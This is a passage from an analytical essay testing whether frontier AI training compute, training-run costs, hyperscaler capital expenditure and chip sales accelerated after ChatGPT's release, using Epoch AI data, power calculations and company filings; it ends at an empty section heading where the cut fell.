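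Epoch AI considers Lohn's rule more sensitive to outliers than its own, but it found a similar slowdown in 2018 using the top ten models, so the finding does not depend on the rule. The explanation is harder to accept. Epoch AI suggests, without much confidence, that deep learning experiments in the early 2010s were small compared with the hardware already available, so researchers could scale them up quickly until about 10^22 FLOP, when they began to need large dedicated clusters. If so, the slowdown was the end of an easy phase and did not have to continue. Lohn wrote a year after ChatGPT's release, and the compute of frontier language models has kept growing about 5x a year since.

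### Language models caught up with the rest of AI

Language models need separate treatment because they started far behind the frontier. In 2017 the largest AI systems played games or recognized images, and language models used much less compute. From then until May 2024, the compute of notable language models grew 9.5x a year, about twice as fast as the frontier of the whole field. Once the largest language models reached the frontier, they could keep growing as fast as before only if the whole frontier sped up to match. They reached it around the release of GPT-3, and their growth fell to about the frontier's rate.

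Comparisons of growth before and after ChatGPT depend on when the earlier period starts and which models it includes. If it runs from 2017 to 2022 and includes only language models, it contains three years of catching up, so growth will seem to fall after ChatGPT even if nothing changed in 2022. Starting in 2020 removes most of the catching up but leaves only two and a half years of data. Including all notable models also avoids the problem, but it adds many small systems that no company would have built to compete with its rivals.

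### A median that rose 48-fold in a year

Clancy and Naugle (2026), in *AI Sovereignty*, show how much the small systems can matter. They wanted a growth rate for a model of national AI power, and calculated the median training compute of the notable models in Epoch AI's database for each year. It rose 48-fold in 2024 and 1.35-fold in 2025. They attributed the surge to the arrival and rapid development of large language models, and used the lower figure for their projections. Their paper also gives the mean and the maximum, from which the growth factors in the last two rows follow:

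| Year | Models | Median (FLOP) | Mean (FLOP) | Maximum (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 65 | 6.3 × 10^22 | 2.1 × 10^24 | 5.0 × 10^25 |
| 2024 | 48 | 3.0 × 10^24 | 6.2 × 10^24 | 3.8 × 10^25 |
| 2025 | 37 | 4.1 × 10^24 | 4.0 × 10^25 | 5.0 × 10^26 |
| Growth in 2024 | | 48x | 3.0x | 0.76x |
| Growth in 2025 | | 1.35x | 6.5x | 13x |

Median compute grew very quickly in 2024 and then nearly stopped growing, while maximum compute fell in 2024 and rose sharply in 2025. The three columns come from the same models, so at most one of these trends can describe the frontier. The median's does not, because it tracks the middle of the list. The list also shrank from 65 models to 37, and its smallest entry rose about 12,000-fold between 2023 and 2024. When small models disappear from a list, its median rises even if nobody trains anything larger.

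The rules for entering the database make such shifts likely. In 2024, a model counted as notable if its paper had more than 1,000 citations. Epoch AI has since raised the threshold to 5,000, which hardly any paper can pass within a year or two. A recent model therefore has to qualify in some other way, for example by setting a benchmark record, having over a million monthly users, or costing more to train than $1 million or 1% of the cost of the most expensive model to date, whichever is greater. The cost criterion selects recent models partly on what the trend is supposed to measure. Epoch AI adds prominent models within days but may take months to add less prominent ones, so the newest part of the list is also skewed toward large models for a while.

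### How large a change the data could reveal

Even with a perfect list of models, a moderate change in growth could go unnoticed. An analyst can estimate the chance of detecting it with a power calculation. Suppose growth went from 4x to 6x a year when ChatGPT came out. On a logarithmic scale, the slope would rise by log(6) − log(4) = 0.176 orders of magnitude a year. This would be a substantial acceleration, because after three years the largest models would use more than three times as much compute as on the old trend.

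Now suppose the analyst has 15 frontier models from the three years before the break and 15 from the three years after, spaced evenly, one every 0.2 years. The models do not lie exactly on the trend line. Assume that they typically miss it by 0.35 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 2.2. The standard error of a slope, meaning the typical error from chance alone, is

standard error = scatter / √Σ(t − mean t)²

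For 15 evenly spaced models the sum is 11.2, so the standard error is 0.35 / 3.35 = 0.105. The difference between two such slopes has a standard error √2 times as large, or 0.148. The true change of 0.176 is about 1.2 standard errors, but the usual test requires an observed difference of at least 1.96 standard errors, so an analyst would detect this acceleration only about 22% of the time. An analyst would have an 80% chance of detecting a change only if growth rose from 4x to more than 10x a year.

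These assumptions are generous. For the ten largest language models, Epoch AI's cross-validation errors are 0.42 to 0.51 for the simple exponential and the two curves with a break, and 0.64 for the hyperbolic curve. These figures are apparently in squared orders of magnitude, so the three better curves imply a scatter of 0.65 to 0.7 orders of magnitude. At 0.65, the chance of detecting the change drops to about 10%. The calculation also treats each model as independent, although many come from the same few companies, and it assumes that the analyst tests only November 2022. That date is a fair choice for a test of the race, but larger training runs take time to prepare, so an effect might appear a year or two later. Testing several dates makes a false alarm more likely, so it requires a stricter test. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) runs a similar check for capability scores, trying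 its method on synthetic data before searching the real series for an acceleration.

Failing to find a break in training compute is thus weak evidence that growth stayed the same, though it does count against very large changes. With the smaller scatter and five models a year, an 80% chance of detecting a rise in growth from 4x to 6x would require 5.3 years of data on each side of ChatGPT. With a scatter of 0.65, it would require eight years on each side, which means waiting until late 2030. The earlier period would then reach back to 2014 and include the slowdowns of 2018 and 2020.

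## The cost of a single training run

A company that wants to catch a rival decides how much to spend on its next model, and the amount of compute follows from that. Cost should therefore respond to competition more directly than training compute does. Cost is also harder to estimate than compute, because researchers start from an uncertain figure for chip time and then work out what that time cost the developer.

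### Two ways to price a run

Developers keep their chips after training a model and use them for the next one or for serving customers. It therefore makes sense to charge a run only for the value that the hardware loses while the run lasts. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, estimated this amortized cost and added electricity. They assumed that hardware loses value as fast as newer chips improve on it, by 0.14 orders of magnitude a year, which leaves 72% after one year. Their formula for the hardware is

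amortized cost = value per chip at the start × (chip-hours / 8,760) × 0.32

Here 8,760 is the number of hours in a year, and 0.32 is the yearly rate of depreciation, 0.14 × ln(10). Suppose a chip costs $20,000, including its share of the server and network, and the run begins a year after the chip became available. The chip is then worth about $14,500, and a 90-day run uses up $1,150 of that. With 10,000 such chips, the run costs $11.5 million before electricity, although the developer paid $200 million for the cluster. The study's estimates for GPT-4 are $800 million to buy the hardware and $40 million for the final run.

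The alternative is to multiply the chip-hours by the chip's hourly cloud rental price. This is simpler, and the rent also covers buildings and maintenance. But the rent includes the cloud company's profit, which Google does not pay when it trains on its own chips, and large customers negotiate discounts. Cost estimates based on rental prices were about twice as high on average.

The amortized figure leaves out the data center building, its staff and the interest on any loans. It also assumes the developer has another use for the cluster afterward, so it understates how much money the developer risks. Neither method covers researchers' pay, training data or experiments before the final run.

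Cottier and colleagues could check their estimates against only two models. For OPT-175B, they estimated $1.5 million from rental prices and $0.7 million from amortization, while Meta's training log implies $1.98 million. For BLOOM, the final run's share of the project's budget was about $1.2 million, which falls between their two estimates for that model. By their own reckoning, the true amortized cost of a model that ran on GPUs could differ from their estimate three- or fourfold in either direction. For TPUs, which Google designs for its own use and does not sell, the margin is fivefold. Growth rates are more reliable because an error that affects every model equally cancels out.

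### What GPT-4 and Gemini cost to develop

Altman's figure of more than $100 million for GPT-4 is well above $40 million, but the two probably cover different things. Cottier and colleagues also estimated the full cost of developing four models, including experiments and staff. On that basis, the hardware cost for GPT-4 rises to $90 million. Hardware made up 47% to 64% of the total across the four models, which would put GPT-4's total at roughly $140 million to $190 million.

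Staff accounted for 29% to 49% of the total and energy for 2% to 6%. Server components other than the AI chips accounted for 15% to 22% and the network between servers for 9% to 13%, which leaves about a quarter for the chips. Gemini Ultra had the highest staff share, 49%, partly because its paper lists 941 contributors, compared with 284 for GPT-4. Its final run cost an estimated $30 million, less than GPT-4's, even though it used more than twice the compute. Google pays no Nvidia markup on TPUs, and by the study's estimate the chips had already lost more than half their value when training began.

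### Why 2.4x became 3.5x

The first version of the study covered 45 frontier models, defined as those among the ten largest by training compute at release. Their amortized cost grew 2.4x a year from 2016 to the end of 2023, with a 95% interval of 2.0x to 3.1x. The estimate was 2.6x when cost was based on rental prices, and 2.9x when models trained on TPUs were left out. A revised version with 41 models also found 2.4x. Only the last year of data falls after ChatGPT's release, so the estimate mostly reflects growth before it.

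By comparison, Epoch AI's current figure of 3.5x a year looks like a large acceleration. But its dashboard attaches no start date or method to the figure, and a separate list of costs from Epoch AI, which runs up to Grok 4, still carries the old 2.4x. The list makes it possible to see what moves the number. These are the growth rates from straight lines fitted to the logarithm of the listed costs:

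| Models on the list | Number | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| September 2016–December 2023 | 51 | 2.4x |
| September 2016–July 2025 | 59 | 2.8x |
| January 2020–December 2023 | 30 | 4.6x |
| January 2020–July 2025 | 38 | 4.6x |
| January 2020–July 2025, language models only | 33 | 4.0x |

The top row reproduces the 2024 result. Adding the models of 2024 and 2025 raises the growth rate a little, while moving the start from 2016 to 2020 nearly doubles it, even without the new models. The early years include expensive game-playing systems such as OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2 and cost $4 million in 2019, twice as much as GPT-3. Several runs in 2020 and 2021 were very cheap, including two at $4,000, so a line that begins in 2020 starts low and climbs steeply.

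None of these fits gives exactly 3.5x, but the figure appears on the dashboard directly after the 5x growth in compute for frontier language models since 2020. Both rates most likely describe the same recent group of language models. In that case, most of the rise from 2.4x comes from a new start date and a narrower choice of models, so the change from 2.4x to 3.5x is not a comparison of the years before and after ChatGPT.

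Whether cost growth sped up or slowed down after ChatGPT depends on two of the 38 models in the list. Costs grew 3.2x a year from January 2020 to November 2022 and 4.7x a year from GPT-4 to Grok 4. Without Grok 4, the later rate falls to 2.1x. GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, and counting it in the earlier period raises the later rate to 8.3x.

Among only the most prominent runs, cost grew at almost the same rate before and after GPT-4. From GPT-3 ($2 million) to GPT-4 ($40 million), it rose 20-fold in 2.8 years, or 2.9x a year. From GPT-4 to Grok 4 ($500 million), it rose 12.5-fold in 2.3 years, or 3.0x a year. Starting from OpenAI Five instead of GPT-3 would lower the earlier rate to 2.0x a year and suggest that the race made costs grow faster. GPT-3 is the better starting point for a race between chatbots, but the result depends on that choice.

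Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023), which used only models published by July 2022, appears to offer stronger evidence of an acceleration. It found that costs for 25 large-scale systems had grown about 1.6x a year since 2015, with a 90% interval of 1.3x to 2.5x. Extending that trend gives $80 million for a large system at the start of 2030, a level that Grok 4 passed more than four years early. But the old rate was low partly because AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, which also distort the compute trend, were so expensive in 2017. The paper's adjusted long-range forecast did not rely on the trend for the near future, and started instead from an assumed cost of $380 million in 2025. That is close to Grok 4's estimated $500 million, although the assumption relied partly on judgment and its interval ran from $55 million to $1.5 billion.

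### How compute can grow faster than cost

The cost of a training run depends on the number of chips, the length of the run and the hourly price of each chip, but not on the speed of the chips. Faster chips therefore add compute without adding cost, as long as their hourly price is no higher.

At a constant price per chip-hour, multiplying the growth rates that Epoch AI found for the parts of compute in models since 2018 gives

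cost: 1.69 (number of chips) × 1.53 (length of run) = 2.6x a year

compute: 1.69 × 1.53 × 1.41 (chip speed) = 3.6x a year

The result for cost is close to the 2.4x to 2.6x of the 2024 study. The result for compute is lower than Epoch AI's direct estimate of 4.2x for the same group, because many models lack data on at least one of the three parts. For models with data on all three, the product grows 4.3x. If compute grows 5x a year, dividing by 1.41 gives cost growth of 3.5x, the figure on the dashboard. The earlier calculation from performance per dollar gave much the same result, even though newer chips cost more to buy.

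Among the ten largest models at any time, more chips account for about 40% of the growth in training compute, longer runs for 33% and faster chips for 27%. These shares are calculated from logarithms because the three factors multiply. Among the five largest models, the share from more chips rises to 48%. Higher utilization may have contributed another 1.1x a year, but Epoch AI left it out because it has figures for only 22 models.

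Lengthening runs can add to compute growth only up to a point. A developer that waits can start with better chips and methods, so beyond some length a run would achieve less than a shorter one that began later. Epoch AI puts this limit at about nine months. The length of frontier language model runs has grown 1.4x a year since 2020 and would reach the limit around 2027, with a 90% interval of 2025 to 2029. To keep compute growing 5x a year after that, developers would have to increase the number of chips per run by 3.5x a year instead of 2.5x. The cost of buying the cluster would then grow faster than before, but the amortized cost would not, since the chip-hours would be the same.

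### Runs in 2025 and 2026

Grok 4, at an estimated $500 million, is the most expensive training run with a published estimate. Rental prices roughly support that number, since Epoch AI's figure of 246 million H100-hours would cost $370 million to $740 million at $1.50 to $3 an hour. If costs had grown 2.4x a year from GPT-4, a run in July 2025 would have cost about $300 million. At 3.5x a year, it would have cost about $730 million. The Grok 4 estimate lies between these two amounts, and its error range easily covers both.

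Other runs in 2025 were far cheaper. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, about as much as GPT-4 had two years earlier. In April 2024, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that developers would probably spend close to $1 billion on a single run that year. No run on Epoch AI's list for 2024 cost more than $50 million, but the list does not include every large model.

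There is hardly any evidence for 2026. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* puts the record cost in Epoch AI's database at roughly ten times GPT-4's as of July 2026, which fits Grok 4 still holding the record a year after its release. If costs have kept rising since Grok 4, the most expensive run of December 2026 would cost about $1.7 billion at a growth rate of 2.4x a year, or $2.9 billion at 3.5x. Developers have not disclosed enough to tell whether anyone has paid that much.

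### Most compute goes elsewhere

Before a final run, developers train smaller versions, test ideas and generate synthetic data. They also train models that they never release. For models up to 2023, Cottier and colleagues estimated that total development compute was 1.2 to 4 times that of the final run, with a median of 2.2. At the median, the final run would be a little under half of the total. BLOOM's final run used 37% of the project's energy.

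More recent shares are much lower. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimated that final runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's 2024 spending on R&D compute, or about $500 million of $5 billion. Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, published their research spending when they went public in January 2026. Denain and Wu estimated the training cost of the companies' released models, which gave shares of 22.6% for MiniMax and 12.3% for Z.ai.

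The fall from nearly half to about a tenth is partly due to a change in definition. The older estimate covers work toward one model, while the newer ones cover all of a company's research, including basic research that may never lead to a product. The new shares are also uncertain. One video model accounts for about 40% of MiniMax's estimated training cost, and without that model's product family the company's share drops to 12.2%. Final runs also make up a larger share of operations than of spending, because experiments leave chips idle more often.

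Even so, a company could now double its research effort without making its final runs larger. Competition may also affect the split between research and final runs. A company behind the frontier can copy what has worked for others and skip many experiments, which should raise the share that goes to final runs. MiniMax fits this pattern, and Anthropic has accused it of collecting more than 13 million exchanges with Claude to train on. Z.ai does not fit, and three companies are too few to show whether the pattern holds generally.

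Serving users takes another large part of the compute. The table gives shares of total expenses, calculated from figures Epoch AI compiled from news reports on Anthropic and from the two Chinese companies' filings.

| Company and period | Total expenses | Research compute | Serving users | Staff and other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | $9.7 billion | 42% | 28% | 30% |
| MiniMax, first three quarters of 2025 | $314 million | 45% | 12% | 43% |
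| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $312 million | 59% | 3% | 38% |

If OpenAI's 9.6% also held for Anthropic, final runs would have cost Anthropic about $400 million in 2025, or 4% of its expenses.

In November 2026, Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* put the growth of compute spending at 4x a year for Anthropic and 3x for OpenAI. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. These growth rates are close to the 3.5x for a single run, so total compute budgets and the cost of the largest runs may have risen at about the same rate. Anthropic's figures begin only after ChatGPT's release, so its growth rate can't be compared with an earlier one.

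Customer demand, as well as rivalry, could drive this spending. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports that Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in revenue in the first half of 2026, nearly twice what it spent on compute and infrastructure. A company in that position has reason to buy more computing power just to serve its existing customers.

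## Industry spending and the computing power it bought

OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computing power from larger companies that own data centers. Every quarter, those companies have to report their capital expenditure, which is what they spend on buildings, chips and other long-lived assets. These figures therefore involve much less guesswork than estimates of training compute or the cost of a training run. The largest companies raised their capital expenditure by about 30% a year before ChatGPT and have raised it by about 70% a year since the spring of 2023. The computing power sold each quarter jumped sixfold in 2023, but its growth then fell back to about 2.5x a year, close to the pace of the years before ChatGPT.

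### Capital expenditure before and after 2022

Companies define capital expenditure differently when they talk to investors. Microsoft includes finance leases, under which it obtains equipment now and pays for it over time, and Alphabet does not. Epoch AI therefore went to the official filings of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle and added up cash payments for property and equipment plus new finance leases. From the second quarter of 2023, just after GPT-4 came out, to the end of 2025, the total grew 72% a year, with a 90% interval of 66% to 78%. Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4's release* rounds this to 70% and puts the 2025 total at nearly half a trillion dollars. ("Hyperscaler" is the industry's word for a company that runs data centers on this scale.)

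Epoch AI's series only starts in 2022, so the table uses Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* for the years up to 2025 and the companies' own guidance for 2026.

| Year | Capital expenditure | Change from previous year |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $97 billion | – |
| 2021 | $131 billion | +35% |
| 2022 | $159 billion | +21% |
| 2023 | $154 billion | −3% |
| 2024 | $241 billion | +56% |
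| 2025 | $416 billion | +73% |
| 2026 (guidance) | $720–740 billion | +73% to +78% |

Vanguard does not name the companies, but they are almost certainly Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft. The 2022 total matches the sum of the four companies' figures in Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX* (2023), and the 2025 total matches the one in Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX 2025 Retrospective*. The 2026 guidance comes from Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026), which also found that the four spent over $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier. Oracle projects spending of about $50 billion, according to Futurum's *AI Capex 2026* (2026), which would bring the total for the five companies to between $770 billion and $790 billion. Epoch AI's trend line pointed to $770 billion, so spending shows no sign of slowing yet.

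The best available figures for the years before 2020 come from Voronoi, a site that publishes data graphics. According to Voronoi, the four companies' spending rose from $23.8 billion in 2015 to $94.2 billion in 2020, an average of 32% a year. In Vanguard's figures, spending grew by an average of 28% a year from 2020 to 2022.

Epoch AI's 72% growth rate looks higher because it starts from the low point in 2023. In a separate Voronoi graphic, the five companies' spending rises from $162 billion in 2022 to $448 billion in 2025, which is 40% a year. The dip had little to do with AI at first. Amazon had built far too many warehouses during the pandemic, and its spending fell 9% in 2022. S&P Global (2023) quoted Amazon's finance chief as expecting spending to fall again in 2023, with less going to warehouses and more to AI. But Amazon's cloud division, AWS, also cut its capital expenditure that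 year, and so did Meta. Google took more than a year after its "code red" to build noticeably faster, according to Platformonomics. Microsoft, which hosted ChatGPT and was already short of capacity, raised its spending by 45% in 2023, and was the only one of the four companies that clearly spent more because of the AI race in its first full year.

Extending the 32% trend from 2020 gives about $370 billion for 2025 and $490 billion for 2026. Spending was still below that trend in 2024 and only 12% above it in 2025, but is about 50% above it in 2026. Part of the steep growth in 2024 and 2025 was therefore a recovery from a pause. But a trend for data centers alone would probably be flatter, because the 32% trend ends in the year when Amazon's warehouse spending soared. A rebound should also fade once spending returns to normal, whereas growth has exceeded 50% for three years in a row and the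 rate has risen each year. I take this as a real increase in the growth rate, visible in the annual totals from 2024 and at Microsoft from 2023.

According to S&P Global (2026), the five companies' share of S&P 500 capital expenditure rose from 13% in 2020 to 30% in 2025. Neither inflation nor a general investment boom can explain that increase.

### The jump in chip sales in 2023

To add up different chips, Epoch AI converts each into H100-equivalents, meaning the number of Nvidia H100s with the same peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic. It estimates sales from company revenue, chip prices and analysts' reports, as its *AI Chip Sales* explains. Most of the uncertainty intervals run from about two-thirds of the estimate to about 1.5 times it.

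Epoch AI's table of quarterly chip sales adds up to about 91,000 H100-equivalents for the last quarter of 2022 and 534,000 for the last quarter of 2023, a 5.9-fold rise. The 2022 figure is slightly too low because it covers only two months of Google's chips, and correcting for that reduces the rise to about 5.5-fold. Most of the increase came from the H100, whose quarterly sales rose from 32,000 to 422,000.

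The four big companies quadrupled their AI chip purchases in 2023 even as their total capital expenditure fell. They could do this by spending less on warehouses and ordinary servers, because chips were still a small part of their budgets. Buyers worldwide spent about $39 billion on AI chips that year, a quarter of the four companies' total capital expenditure. Total capital expenditure figures alone therefore don't show the industry's fastest reaction to ChatGPT.

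No comparable sales series exists for the years before 2022. The closest substitute is an older Epoch AI estimate of the total computing power of Nvidia chips in operation, which grew 2.3x a year from 2019 to the end of 2024. That total grew 2.5x a year until the end of 2022 and 2.1x a year afterward, so the installed stock did not grow faster after ChatGPT, even though sales surged. The record sales of late 2023 added to a stock that had built up over several years, and Epoch AI assumes that a chip starts work three months after its sale. The stock grew 1.7x in 2023 and 2.7x in 2024.

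The two datasets also differ on the size of the surge. Adjusted for the three-month delay, Nvidia's net additions rose three- to fourfold during 2023 in the older data and 5.8-fold in the newer data. The older data show less growth mainly because they include about twice as many A100s, the H100's predecessor, for 2022, which raises the baseline.

Epoch AI sees signs that growth in quarterly additions has slowed further since 2024, but the apparent slowdown is not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found the same 2.5x growth rate for leading individual systems, in a dataset that starts in 2019.

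 The hardware cost of such a system doubled every year, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers*.

Epoch AI's figure of 3.3x annual growth in chip sales since 2022 does not by itself establish a lasting acceleration, because it includes the jump of 2023 and counts AMD, Amazon and Huawei only from 2024. In the first quarter they are included, these three manufacturers supply one-fourth of the computing power in the table. Without them, the rise over the previous quarter would be 1.3-fold instead of 1.7-fold. Epoch AI later revised the value of Amazon's Trainium2 sales in that quarter from $500 million to about $60 million.

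### Why the first extra dollars bought so little

In 2023, customers wanted more H100s than Nvidia could deliver. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes the processors Nvidia designs, then mounts them next to stacks of very fast memory on a shared base, a step called advanced packaging. Few production lines could do this, and only a few companies made the memory. Expanding either takes time, so a buyer with more money could outbid someone else or join the queue, but could not make the total supply grow much faster.

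The sales data fit this account. Quarterly H100 sales rose about 24-fold from late 2022 to the third quarter of 2024. Epoch AI estimates that an H100 cost $30,000 in 2023 and $28,000 in 2024, a much smaller fall than one would expect from such an increase in supply.

Nvidia's pricing also kept part of the technical progress from reaching buyers. An H100 is about 3.2 times as fast as an A100 but cost 2.5 times as much ($30,000 instead of $12,000), so buyers got only 27% more performance per dollar. Nvidia's gross margin was still 74.8% in the quarter to 25 October 2026, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026), so customers paid about four times what the products cost to make. A high margin keeps computing power expensive, but it slows growth in computing power only while the margin is rising or when a new generation's price rises almost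 as much as its speed.

Google's TPU v6e, which carries no Nvidia markup, delivers about 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's best chip of late 2025. Epoch AI warns that the comparison favors Google because it uses what Google pays its suppliers rather than what an outside customer would pay.

American export rules had a smaller effect. Chinese customers bought the H20, a slower chip that Nvidia designed to comply with those rules. It offered about a third of the H100's performance per dollar. The H20 accounted for 10% of the world's chip spending in 2024 and lowered that year's average performance per dollar by about 7%.

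Average performance per dollar improved by only 6% a year until mid-2024, then rose steeply once buyers moved to Blackwell, the generation of chips after the H100. Blackwell's share of spending grew from 20% in the last quarter of 2024 to 79% a year later. The average improvement over all three years, 49% a year (90% interval 36% to 66%), therefore combines a long period of slow growth with a later steep rise.

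Shortages have since returned in another form. Hunt, in the International Accounting Bulletin, mentions "explosive growth in memory prices", and *Hyperscalers Hit $700 Billion in 2026 AI Spending Plans* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that Meta raised its spending plans for 2026 partly because components cost more. Some of this year's record spending therefore pays for higher prices rather than more computing power.

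### Multiplying spending by performance per dollar

As with a single training run, growth in computing power equals growth in spending times growth in performance per dollar. Using 1.70 for capital expenditure and 1.49 for performance per dollar gives 1.70 × 1.49 = 2.53, almost exactly the observed 2.5x a year. The agreement is partly luck. The identity holds exactly only for money spent on chips, and capital expenditure is a different sum of money. Epoch AI's quarterly data allow the same calculation with actual chip spending by buyers worldwide, in 2025 dollars:

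| Year | Chip spending | Growth in spending | Growth in performance per dollar | Growth in computing power bought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $39 billion | – | – | – |
| 2024 | $120 billion | 3.1x | 1.23x | 3.8x |
| 2025 | $196 billion | 1.6x | 1.91x | 3.1x |

Nearly all the growth in computing power in 2024 came from higher spending on chips, while in 2025 better chips contributed more than higher spending did. Capital expenditure grew 1.6x in 2024, half as fast as chip spending, and grew slightly faster than chip spending in 2025. The yearly total of computing power grew by more than Epoch AI's figure of 2.5x in both years, partly because the 2023 total includes that spring's low sales and partly because Epoch AI's figure also covers part of 2026, when growth may have been slower.

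Capital expenditure leaves out some spending on AI chips and includes spending on other things, such as the nearly $40 billion that Amazon spent outside AWS in 2025. In the third quarter of 2026, about 35% of Google's spending on technical infrastructure went to data centers and the rest to servers and networking equipment. No company discloses how much of its capital expenditure goes to AI.

It also leaves out everyone else who buys chips. Epoch AI separately estimates that the five companies owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Since then, other buyers' purchases have grown faster. Nvidia reported data center revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter to October 2026, 110% more than a year before. secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026) gives the split in the company's filing as $60.1 billion from hyperscalers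 and $47.5 billion from other customers, whose purchases had nearly tripled. These figures imply that sales to hyperscalers grew about 71%, in line with their capital expenditure.

The 49% annual growth in performance per dollar is adjusted for inflation and the 70% is not, but this makes little difference. Without the adjustment, performance per dollar grew 45% a year, and 1.70 × 1.45 is still about 2.5. The difference in time periods is a bigger problem, because the 49% includes the flat stretch of 2023 and early 2024, whereas the 2.5x begins only in 2024.

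### How leading laboratories outgrow the total

If the amount of computing power added worldwide grows 2.5x a year, the training compute of frontier models cannot grow 5x a year forever. It can for a while, because a laboratory can acquire a larger share of the world's chips, use a larger share of its own chips for a single training run, or make the run longer.

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates how much of the world's AI computing power the leading developers use. OpenAI disclosed that its data centers drew 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Allowing for better chips, that comes to about 100,000, 400,000 and 1.7 million H100-equivalents, so OpenAI's computing power grew about 4x a year. The world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025. At the end of that year, OpenAI used 10% to 15% of what was in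 operation, and the five best-equipped developers together probably used less than half. Much of the rest served other companies' models, or systems that choose which posts and ads people see. Epoch AI calls these estimates tentative because the figures for Google's and Meta's laboratories are largely guesses.

An AI laboratory can increase its share of computing power by renting a rival's existing data center. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1, which has computing power equivalent to about 300,000 H100 chips. Through such deals, competition could speed up one company's model development without changing the total amount of computing power.

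The time until the room runs out follows from the growth rates. If a group of laboratories starts with a share s, it would reach the entire world stock after

t = ln(1/s) / ln(laboratories' growth / world growth)

In Epoch AI's example, OpenAI and Anthropic together hold 20% of the world's AI computing power, and their stock grows 4x a year while the world's grows 3x. They would double their share in about 2.5 years and reach 100% after 5.6. But if quarterly additions to the world's stock keep growing 2.5x a year, growth of the stock will eventually slow to 2.5x too, and at that rate the two companies would reach 100% after 3.4 years. If the five largest developers, with a combined share of perhaps 45%, also grew 4x a year, they would reach 100% after 2.8 years even if the world's stock kept tripling. The real limit would come sooner in each case, because other users will not give up all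 their chips.

After that, laboratories could keep increasing their computing power 4x a year only if the whole industry's computing power grew that fast too. With performance per dollar improving 1.49x a year, industry spending would have to grow 4 / 1.49 = 2.7x a year instead of 1.7x. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, spending would pass $7 trillion in 2029, roughly 7% of the world's current economic output.

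Even growth of 1.7x a year is becoming hard to pay for. The five companies' cash capital expenditure grew about 70% a year through early 2026, while the cash from their operations grew only 23%. Epoch AI calculated that capital expenditure would overtake operating cash around the third quarter of 2026. Fitzgerald found that Amazon, Google and Meta all spent more than their operations brought in that quarter. The companies remain profitable and can borrow, and they have told investors to expect higher spending in 2027. If spending levelled off, the stock of chips would still increase for years, but much more slowly than the laboratories are used to.

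## How long money takes to become a trained model

The money companies began spending in 2023 could not produce a larger model right away. A company first has to commit the funds, order chips, find a building with enough power, and install and connect the chips. Training then takes months, and testing can take months more. For GPT-4 the whole process took about two years, so a model released in 2023 could reflect decisions made in 2021.

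### GPT-4 finished training before ChatGPT came out

According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, a safety document that accompanied the model, GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, three months before ChatGPT's release. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to test it that month. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, later disclosed that the company had built a supercomputing center in Iowa exclusively so that OpenAI could train GPT-4. *A.I. tools fueled a 34% spike in Microsoft’s water consumption* (O'Brien and Fingerhut, 2023) reports that Microsoft's data centers in West Des Moines, Iowa, took in about 11.5 million gallons of water in July 2022, 6% of all the water used in the district. This is consistent with the August date but doesn't prove it, because the figure covers several data centers in a hot month.

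OpenAI drew partly on what it had learned from ChatGPT when it adjusted GPT-4's behavior before release. But it reported that the model's capabilities seemed to come mainly from pretraining, and that the later adjustments did not improve its exam results. GPT-4's capabilities, like its training compute, therefore mostly predate the race.

Microsoft began investing in OpenAI in 2019, three years before ChatGPT's release. It invested $1 billion that year, $2 billion in 2021 and $10 billion in 2023, according to Quartz (2026). Satya Nadella described these deals in May 2026, when he testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Each combined an investment with a technology agreement, and Microsoft agreed to provide custom-built supercomputers, as Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman Day 9* (2026) reports. The first of these machines had 10,000 of Nvidia's V100 chips and trained GPT-3. Lockwood's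 *Microsoft supercomputers* quotes a Microsoft executive who said that the company delivered the machine for GPT-4 in 2022. OpenAI wrote in March 2023 that it had spent the past two years rebuilding its software and designing that machine with Microsoft, which puts the start of the project in early 2021.

Microsoft's first two investments totaled $3 billion, well above the estimated $800 million cost of GPT-4's hardware. No public account traces the money to specific chips, but Microsoft made both investments before the race began.

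Even the third investment, announced by OpenAI less than eight weeks after ChatGPT's release, had been in preparation for much longer. GeekWire describes an internal email from April 2022, when Microsoft was preparing to invest the $10 billion, in which Nadella wrote that he did not want Microsoft to become IBM while OpenAI became the next Microsoft. In October, SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI reportedly in advanced talks to raise funding from Microsoft* (2022) noted that the amount was still unclear. Fortune (2023) reported in January that the companies had been talking for months and that documents sent to investors gave the end of 2022 as the target for closing the deal. Microsoft was therefore planning to invest more before ChatGPT's release, although ChatGPT's success may have changed the final terms.

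Sorting models by release date places GPT-4 after ChatGPT, even though it was trained before ChatGPT came out. This alone changes the measured growth in training costs a great deal.

### From funding to release

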